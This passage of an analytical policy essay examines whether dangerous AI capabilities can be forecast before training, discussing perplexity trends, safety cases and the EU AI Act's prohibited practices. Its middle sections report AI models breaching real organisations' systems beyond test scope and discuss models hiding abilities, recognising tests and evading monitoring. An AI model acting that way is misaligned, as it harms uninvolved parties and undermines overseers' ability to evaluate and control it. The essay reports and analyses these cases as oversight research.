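If OpenAI's rewritten framework specifies how much risk may remain after safeguards, and a level of ability at which OpenAI would stop regardless of its safeguards, a future test result could rule out a capability. If it again requires only safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient, a Critical rating will still be a conditional permission.

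A harder test would come if a model reached a threshold, its safeguards failed, and a rival released a similar one. If the developer then kept its model off the market for a year and stopped training more capable ones, the threshold would be hard to describe as a formality. A delay of a few weeks doesn't show whether the threshold is a formality, because a company might need that long to finish its safeguards even if it had never considered stopping.

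Independent researchers could also measure how much protection the restricted releases provided. They would need to know how many serious flaws defenders found with Mythos and Astra, how many they repaired before comparable models became widely available, and how many attacks criminals carried out using Mythos and Astra. If defenders repaired most of the flaws first, holding back the advanced functions was worthwhile. If attackers exploited them first, the companies would have to explain why they judged the safeguards sufficient, and an outside authority would have a stronger claim to make that judgement next time.

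## Whether a capability can be judged before it is built

OpenAI tested Astra and learned that it might have reached the "Critical" level. A public body ruling on whether such a model should exist would have had to decide before it was built, without test results. Whether it could have decided sensibly depends on how well people can predict what a model will be able to do.

Practices are easier to judge in advance than capabilities. A legislature can judge applicant-ranking software before anyone writes it, because the software has a stated purpose. Nobody designs a general-purpose model one ability at a time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. A legislature could decide from a description alone that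 no AI should be able to design a new pathogen. But to stop anyone from building such an AI, it would also have to know which training runs would produce that ability.

### When legal duties begin

Most duties under the EU AI Act begin after a system exists. Article 2(8) exempts most research and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market. Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models developed and used only for scientific research.

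The rules for general-purpose models apply earlier in development. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Providers can often know this before training ends, because they have to book computing power in advance. Article 55 also requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from development. But these duties apply to companies that place models on the market, and the Act's preamble exempts models that a company uses only for certain internal purposes. The most likely reading is that a company must account for how it developed a model it plans to market, but not a model it never supplies to anyone.

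The companies' own compliance documents follow similar timing. OpenAI applies its framework for EU and Californian law to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might evade human oversight. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Both companies also have voluntary policies that cover models still in development, but regulators have much less power to enforce those.

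### Tests that caused harm

This timing matters partly because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their abilities internally. Hugging Face had not bought the models or agreed to take part in the tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI then tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems.

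Other evaluators had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's first search of the records missed one case from January, which it did not find until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

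The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

In both sets of tests, the evaluators had switched off the safeguards that customers get, as is normal when testing what a model can do. Such accidents count against a legal timetable that starts when a model is sold, but they are not a reason to stop testing, because better isolation should prevent most of them.

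### A discovery that deletion cannot undo

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

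Testing before release was useful here. Both companies had planned to replace their own vulnerable cryptography several years from now, but they now plan to do it in the first half of 2027, and others have reason to hurry too. If the companies had released the models untested, criminals might have found the weaknesses first.

However, two companies already had this ability when the results came in, so anyone who thought AI should not have it was too late. Deleting the models would not make the researchers forget what they had learned. With Astra, a government could at least have ordered OpenAI to destroy the model, which would have removed most of the ability.

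The episode also contains the best evidence that people can prepare for an ability before it exists. In 2024, after years of work, the US standards agency NIST published its first full standards for the replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography. It did so because cryptographers expected a large enough quantum computer to break the older methods, though nobody had such a computer or knew when someone would. The weaknesses that the AI models found don't affect the new standards either, because the new standards rely on different mathematics.

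But defenders need less foresight than regulators do. Cryptographers only had to expect that someone would eventually be able to break the old methods. They did not foresee that general-purpose AI models would find weaknesses first, but this made little difference to their work. A regulator who wanted to prevent that ability would have had to identify the training runs that led to it.

### What success and failure show

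An evaluation can give much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Breaking into a well-protected program under fair conditions shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model failed at those particular tasks, with the tools and attempts it was given.

An evaluation can miss an ability by chance alone. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack once in every 100 independent attempts. An evaluator who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no success (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), while a criminal who lets the model try 500 times has a better than 99% chance of at least one. More attempts would fix that problem, but someone else may still find a better way to use the model. thezvi warned in 2023 that no small team, however skilled, can bring out a model's full abilities the way the internet will after release.

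In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly the most the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities without more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this view partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

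A model might also fail on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

### METR's review of Anthropic's report

That report is the most detailed public attempt to argue from such evidence that a developer's models are safe enough. Part of it covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), tended to agree in October that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

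The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

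To argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous, someone has to infer that inability from the model's failures, which are the weaker kind of evidence.

METR had much more access when it examined another part of the report, on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk of catastrophe low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If experts with unusual access cannot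 be certain whether an existing model has crossed a threshold, they will struggle even more with a model that nobody has trained.

### Perplexity as an early warning

Pachocki thinks developers can see some of what is coming by tracking perplexity, the measure that OpenAI would use, along with others, to set agreed limits on development:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose a line of code has four tokens, to which a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the average of −log p is (log 256)/4, or log 4, and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have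 a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The loss is 1.39 for the weaker model in the example and 0.69 for the better one.

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of company code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. The figures are for base models, before reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at METR fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

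So anyone who had extrapolated the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have been badly wrong about 2026. Estimates of the acceleration range from four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. The LessWrong user gw (2026) objects in *gw's Shortform* that the jump may be a backlog, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and the gains from two years of research then arrived at once. If so, the new rate may not last, in which case extrapolating it would overestimate progress.

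### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), replied to Pachocki in December with Anthropic's own loss record and several objections to using loss as a limit. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not register what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Some of Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out in a table, compare loss with an index of general ability:

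| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models in the table have almost the same loss, but their scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

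Kaplan also objects that a developer could shift its figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Kaplan would track several things together, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

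Companies also cannot compare their numbers directly. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity. If the line of code above were split into eight tokens instead of four, and its overall probability were still 1/256, the perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, even though the model predicted the line no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this if everyone used the same text.

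Even so, loss has an advantage over computing power, the basis of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says much of the recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on operations misses these gains, but a limit on loss would catch those made in pretraining.

### Loss and particular dangers

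Changes in models' loss have not always matched changes in their ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four measures of ability sped up after 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Yet the losses of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were almost the same as GPT-4o's. In 2026, by contrast, the loss of OpenAI's models fell sharply, but two broad indexes of ability showed no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which affects their scores on the indexes but not their loss.

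A regulator would need to know something more specific than a model's general ability. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2), but adds, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be". Pachocki warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them today, and that models may by then be more aware of being evaluated. A loss of 0.69 would mean that a model predicts code as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, but nobody could tell from that whether the model can break a cipher.

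This is partly because loss is an average. Suppose only 100 of the million tokens in a test text depend on knowing how to carry out some dangerous procedure. A model that learns the procedure might raise its probability for each of those tokens from 1/100 to 1/2. The average loss would then fall by 100 × log 50 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.0004. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's loss fell by about that much every day.

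Particular abilities can also appear quickly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. Some other ability could conceivably emerge over a threefold increase or less. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test its models at every doubling of effective computing power, and Anthropic at every fourfold increase. A model tested at fourfold intervals could go from showing no sign of an ability to having it fully between two tests.

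A developer can therefore use predicted loss to tell that a new ability is likely, and perhaps roughly when it will appear. That may be reason enough to slow down, strengthen security or test more widely. But predicted loss doesn't show which ability will appear, so a parliament can't use it to decide whether to accept or refuse a particular one.

### Safety arguments before training continues

A developer that cannot forecast a model's abilities can still be required to explain, before it continues training, why continuing is safe. Engineers in other industries write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as organised, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers write them for decisions about development as well as release.

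OpenAI adopted part of this idea after the summer's incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continue. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

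The guidelines cover how the developer trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Senior leaders responsible for research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The discovery of a new flaw that could undermine the argument, such as a security hole, triggers a plan to suspend every run that depends on that argument. After a serious incident, OpenAI should publish what it found.

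This moves the check earlier, and requiring a written dissent improves on a report that only argues for going ahead. But the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, which starts after pretraining, and Pachocki holds that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining. So the company already has a powerful base model by the time anyone writes the safety case.

The argument also depends on the forecast it was meant to replace. An isolated computer is secure enough only if the model cannot break out of it, so the people who write the case have to assume some limit on what the model will learn. They could state that limit, test for it often during the training run and stop when the model comes close. That would help with abilities they had thought of but do little about an ability nobody was testing for.

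There is little agreed science to draw on. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how large the risk could be even a few months ahead.

### Forecasts that outsiders could check

Developers could measure how well they foresee dangerous abilities by recording their predictions. Before a large training run, a company would give an outside body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, its estimate of the chance that the model will reach each dangerous threshold. The outside body would test the finished model and publish the estimates alongside the results. If the estimates are accurate, about one in five of the abilities given a 20% chance should appear over many runs. The outside body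 would also list any dangerous ability that nobody had named beforehand.

The cryptographic discoveries would make a good first case. Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal records presumably show whether anyone expected the models to find weaknesses in cryptography now in use and, if so, how long before the results they expected it. The companies have withheld the exact timelines, but they could let a trusted outsider read the records.

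If the forecasts proved accurate for specific abilities, an authority could review a planned training run and refuse it before it began, much as a planning office does with a building. If serious abilities kept appearing that no one had predicted, the authority could act in time only by restricting large or highly capable models in general, which would block many harmless abilities along with the dangerous ones.

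## How the EU decided which AI practices to prohibit

A legislature can judge a practice from a description of its purpose and setting, without forecasting what a training run will produce. The EU has prohibited ten AI practices this way. Eight were in Article 5 of the AI Act when the article took effect in February 2025, and legislators added two in 2026. They settled most of the list by political bargaining, and test results played a small part.

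### Red lines and a first list

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. Two of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines" that nobody in Europe should cross. After months of discussion, their proposals included lethal autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

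Metzinger described what followed in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. The group's chair, a former president of Nokia, asked to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and other members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" too. The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. This is one side's account, from someone who lost the argument and called the result ethics washing, but the published text is consistent with it. Two months later, the same group did recommend banning the mass-scale scoring of individuals.

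The Commission also hesitated over face recognition. A draft policy paper leaked in January 2020 raised the possibility of banning the technology in public places for three to five years. The version published in February proposed only a public debate.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included bans on four practices: manipulating people subliminally in harmful ways, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, social scoring by public authorities, and police use of live face recognition and other live biometric identification in public places. The Commission argued that social scoring violates dignity and equality, and that live identification makes people feel constantly watched and may deter them from protesting. It also mentioned that inaccurate systems can discriminate, but most of its arguments would have applied even if the systems had worked perfectly.

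### What Parliament wanted and what governments kept

The EU's data protection authorities thought the list was too short. In a joint opinion of June 2021, they called for a ban on anyone using AI to recognise people in public places by their faces, gait, voices or other bodily signals. They also wanted to ban social scoring by companies, nearly all emotion recognition, and software that uses bodily signals to sort people by ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.

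The European Parliament adopted much of this in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It voted to ban all live searches and to allow searches of recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval. It added bans on predicting crime by profiling people, on building face databases from images scraped from the internet, and on emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. Members described these uses as intrusive and discriminatory.

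National governments, negotiating through the Council, had agreed in December 2022 to extend the social scoring ban to companies. But they wanted more freedom for the police than Parliament did, citing terrorism, missing children and serious crime. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks.

| Prohibited practice | Who pushed for it | Main limit in the final text |
|---|---|---|
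| Manipulation or deception | Commission | Must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Commission; the Council added poverty and social situation | The same |
| Social scoring | Expert group and Commission; the data protection authorities, Council and Parliament extended it to companies | Covers only treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the original behaviour |
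| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Parliament | Covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Untargeted scraping of faces for databases | Parliament | Targeted collection is outside the ban |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Data protection authorities and Parliament | Medical and safety uses; police and border guards are outside the ban |
| Sorting people by race, beliefs or sexual orientation from their bodies | Data protection authorities and Parliament | Labelling of lawfully acquired data |
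| Live biometric searches by police in public | Commission; the data protection authorities and Parliament wanted no exceptions | Three permitted purposes |

Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the same eight bans for Latvian firms. Parliament got nearly everything it wanted on employers, schools and companies that scrape photographs. The most important concessions let governments keep some access to almost every tool their police might use. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for national security.

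Elected politicians therefore made the prior decision for these eight practices, after hearing experts whose advice did not bind them. This matches the division of labour the European court described in the Pfizer case. But a political decision can reflect who had the most to lose as well as what is most harmful, and that partly explains the exceptions for police.

### One face-matching program under three rules

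Suppose a face recognition program wrongly declares a match once in every million comparisons between photographs of two different people. A border agency uses it to check travellers against their own passport photographs. Detectives use it to compare a face from recorded footage with a database of 2 million photographs. Police connect it to street cameras and compare 50,000 passers-by a day with a watchlist of 2,000 people.

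| Use | Comparisons | Expected false matches | Rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one traveller against a passport | 1 | 0.000001 | Not high-risk |
| Searching for one face from recorded footage | 2 million | 2 | High-risk |
| Searching a street live for a day | 100 million | 100 | Prohibited, with exceptions |

The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out software whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, although data protection law still applies to it.

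Police searching recorded footage for a particular suspect must ask a judge or an administrative authority for permission within 48 hours. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone.

Police may use live biometric identification only to find victims of certain crimes or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of serious crime punishable by at least four years in prison. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. They also need permission in advance from a judge or independent authority, although in an emergency they may start without it if they request it within 24 hours. Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it.

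The false matches in the table do not explain the three rules. The live search produces a hundred a day, and each could lead to an innocent person being stopped in the street. If engineers made the program a hundred times more accurate, the live search would produce one false match a day, fewer than a single search of footage produces now. The live search would still be prohibited, and the footage search would still be high-risk.

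Facial recognition has become much more accurate. The US standards agency NIST reported in 2018 that the best programs failed in 0.2% of searches of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% four years earlier. In 2019 it found that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, so some groups can be wrongly stopped far more often than an average error rate suggests. Engineers can measure both kinds of error, and legislators considered them. But their main objections to live searches were that officers act at once, with little chance to check a result, and that whole crowds come under surveillance, however accurate the program is.

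The line between live and recorded searches is harder to defend. The data protection authorities pointed out in 2021 that identifying protesters from footage afterwards can deter people from protesting just as much. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that in effect banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Rights groups called this a breach of Article 5. Attending a march is not one of the 16 kinds of crime that can justify a live search, so searching for marchers live would be unlawful, but the ban might not apply if police waited long enough before matching the images.

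Article 5's ban on live searches also covers only their use by police. A company may still develop and sell the software, and other rules apply to a shop that scans its customers' faces. The EU thus banned one use of a capability while accepting its existence, possession and release.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Legislators gave two main reasons for banning software that infers the emotions of workers and students from their faces, voices or other bodily signals. They doubted the science, because the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even within the same person. They also pointed to the "imbalance of power" at work and in education, where an employer or teacher could use the results against someone who cannot easily refuse.

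The doubts about the science are well founded. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache. Software that treats a scowl as anger would therefore miss most angry people and wrongly label some who are only concentrating as angry.

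A failed test can be enough to reject a system if it shows that the system cannot do the one thing that would justify it, and on this evidence much emotion recognition fails in that way. But if a later system measured heart rate, voice and expression together and identified anger correctly 95% of the time, it would largely answer the doubts about the science. It would also make the imbalance of power worse, because an employer who can reliably tell which employees resent a pay cut has more power over them than one with unreliable software.

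Article 5 has no exception for accurate emotion recognition systems, so even a perfect one would remain prohibited until legislators changed the law. They would have less reason to keep the ban, but the argument about employers' power would still justify it to anyone who thinks workers should be able to keep their feelings to themselves.

The two reasons for the ban also apply at borders, where a scowl is no better evidence of anger and a traveller facing a guard usually has less power than an employee facing a manager. Yet the ban covers only workplaces and schools, and the best explanation is the bargain between Parliament and governments. Parliament had wanted to include police and border guards, but governments refused, and the law classified those uses as high-risk instead.

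In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the bans that explain where the other boundaries lie. A call centre may not track its employees' anger from their voices, but Article 5 does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. Software that detects a driver's fatigue is outside the ban because fatigue is a physical state. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify for the medical or safety exception. The ban also covers recruitment, so it prohibits software that scores how enthusiastic applicants look in a video interview, whereas software that ranks them by their CVs is classed as high-risk.

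### Bans that took effect before the tests

The bans applied from 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines on them appeared two days later, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*. Authorities could impose penalties from August 2025. The guidelines are well over 100 pages long (Inside Privacy's *European Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*) and are not legally binding, as a Commission official stressed in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*.

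Companies can sometimes change a system so that it no longer falls into a prohibited category. *AI Act in practice*, from heise online, gives restrictions on use and clear instructions to users as examples. A provider whose product is close to a prohibited category therefore has to check it against the description in the law. This resembles a compliance test, except that legislators have already decided what happens to a product that fits the description.

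High-risk systems were supposed to meet their requirements from 2 August 2026 or, for AI built into regulated products, a year later. In 2026 legislators moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The original bans will therefore have applied for 34 months before any testing duties apply to the high-risk systems just outside them.

The Commission wanted the duties to begin once it confirmed that the delayed technical standards and other tools were ready, subject to a final deadline. The Council and Parliament chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties could therefore begin before all the standards exist, but companies and the Commission can no longer postpone the duties by finishing the standards late.

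A prohibition does not need a standard for how laboratories measure accuracy, so it could take effect much sooner than rules that do. This timing supports the view that a legislature can decide whether an AI capability should exist without waiting for tests, but it is not evidence that the decision was right.

The postponement also changed the deal made in 2023. Parliament had given up its bans on emotion recognition by police and border guards and on most searches of recorded footage, in return for high-risk duties on those uses. Those duties, including the rule on asking permission to search footage, will now start sixteen months later than agreed. Some police systems may have even longer, since Cooley lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Until the duties apply, the police are still limited by data protection law and national law.

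### The scandal behind the 2026 ban

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act contained no new prohibitions. Early in 2026, users of the social media platform X used its AI assistant, Grok, to generate thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that there was an international outcry and that a Belgian minister backed what became known as the "Grok amendment".

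National governments added a ban on nudification apps to their negotiating position on 13 March, and Parliament adopted a similar one on 26 March. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) quotes an Irish minister calling Ireland a "strong and determined advocate" of the ban. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, led the effort in Parliament, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The governments and Parliament agreed on a text on 7 May, and the ban applied from 2 December. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* lists these steps, which took less than nine months. The original bans had taken almost four years to go from proposal to application.

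Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The law contained both the ban and a postponement of the high-risk duties, so a member who wanted only one of these had to vote for both or neither. The result therefore does not measure support for the ban. One of the two members who steered the law through Parliament told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The other, McNamara, was proud that Parliament had fought for the ban.

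This ban had stronger grounds than most of the earlier ones because people had already suffered the harm. The legislators described the images as sexual violence and abuse, particularly of women, and argued that AI enables this abuse at scale. Some politicians had experienced it themselves. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked four men and 46 women, about one in six of the female members, to deepfake pornography. That count includes members whose names merely appeared in search results or beside links to deepfake tools. The researchers found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, still online.

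### A compliance test inside a prohibition

The 2026 law added two practices to Article 5. The first is supplying or using AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The second is supplying or using AI that generates child sexual abuse material, except where national law gives someone a right to do so.

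A provider breaks either ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose. Legislators rejected the practice itself, as they had with social scoring. A nudity app can be lawful only if it ensures that the person in the picture has agreed, and the preamble calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

Most image generators have many other purposes, so legislators wrote a second rule for them. A provider breaks the ban under this rule if users can predictably and repeatedly get the prohibited material from the system and its safeguards are not "reasonable and adequate" to reliably prevent this. Applying the rule therefore requires testing how well the safeguards work.

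The preamble lists possible safeguards, such as removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive accounts. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material being generated. This standard is looser than reliable prevention, and the European Union set no numerical threshold for either.

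Suppose a large image generator receives a million prohibited requests a month and blocks 99.9% of them, so it produces 1,000 illegal images. A small rival receives 10,000 and blocks 99%, so it produces 100. An authority would act against the small company first if it went by failure rate, but against the large one if it counted victims. It would also have to decide which prompts to test and how many times to rephrase a refused request.

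Legislators left these value judgements, the kind critics find in accuracy tests, to providers, authorities and eventually courts. The same rule applies to child abuse material. Nobody in the debate thought any amount of it was acceptable, but banning every system that could ever produce it might have removed most general image generators from the market. Legislators accepted some remaining risk to keep those generators, and they used the word "reasonable" without stating how much risk it allows.

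Someone who tests whether a model will produce child abuse material may create some, so the preamble says the ban should not prevent legitimate compliance testing where national law provides a defence for it.

The prior decision still has an effect despite the rule about safeguards. A provider cannot defend an app built to undress strangers by showing that it is accurate and keeps its data secure. For general systems, though, the prohibition works much like a safety requirement with an unusually high fine, and its strictness will depend on which tests authorities accept.

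### The first days of enforcement

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), reported with Benjamin Shultz, found that nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still available in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. Only one, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including over 6 million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

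The researchers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight sites removed clothing from her, and six undressed her completely without payment. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), summarising a WIRED report, says the sites' only safeguard was a box users ticked to confirm they had consent. The test images were not prohibited, because the woman did not exist. But the test shows that a stranger could do the same to a real person, because ticking a box does not show that the person consented. Shultz said the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

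A few days is too short a time to judge a law, but some of the delay was avoidable. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* had already described supervision of Article 5 as highly fragmented. A week before the new ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework to enforce it. According to a press release by Austria's Greens (Grüne, 2026), Belgium's draft law had no date set for a vote, and Austria had not named an authority.

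On the first day of the ban, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, rather than the AI Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they stop nudification apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. This may prove more effective than pursuing each site, because people mostly find the apps through app stores. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the site operators may be hard to reach. Shultz and colleagues note that much of the harm comes from small sites, often based outside the EU, and want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility.

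They also want the rules to cover the misuse of models with published weights. The law requires only safeguards that are reasonable given how a provider distributes its system, and it does not hold the provider responsible for users who bypass them through significant technical modification. Someone who strips the safeguards from a published model and sells the result as an app becomes a provider and breaks the ban, but the authorities would find little evidence of a person running the model at home.

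The February 2025 guidelines do not cover the new bans. The Commission published draft guidelines for them on 2 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. If the final version states how to test safeguards and how often they may fail, officials will have given providers a clearer standard on questions that legislators avoided.

### Who can change the list

Under Article 112, the Commission must consider once a year whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 needs changing. It can add uses to the high-risk list itself unless Parliament or the Council objects, but changing the prohibited list requires new legislation. A prohibition is therefore harder to create than a testing duty, and harder for officials to weaken. If emotion recognition became reliable, the Commission could propose lifting the ban on its use at work, but Parliament and national governments would have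 to agree.

The preamble to the 2026 law cites this duty to review the list, but the Commission's proposal did not include the new bans. Governments and Parliament added them after the Grok scandal. The EU had prohibited social scoring based on a description, before any such system was common in Europe. Legislators had the power to act in advance on intimate images too, but they waited until after the scandal, when the apps had existed for years and thousands of people had become victims.

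## Which other institutions have decided, and whether their decisions held

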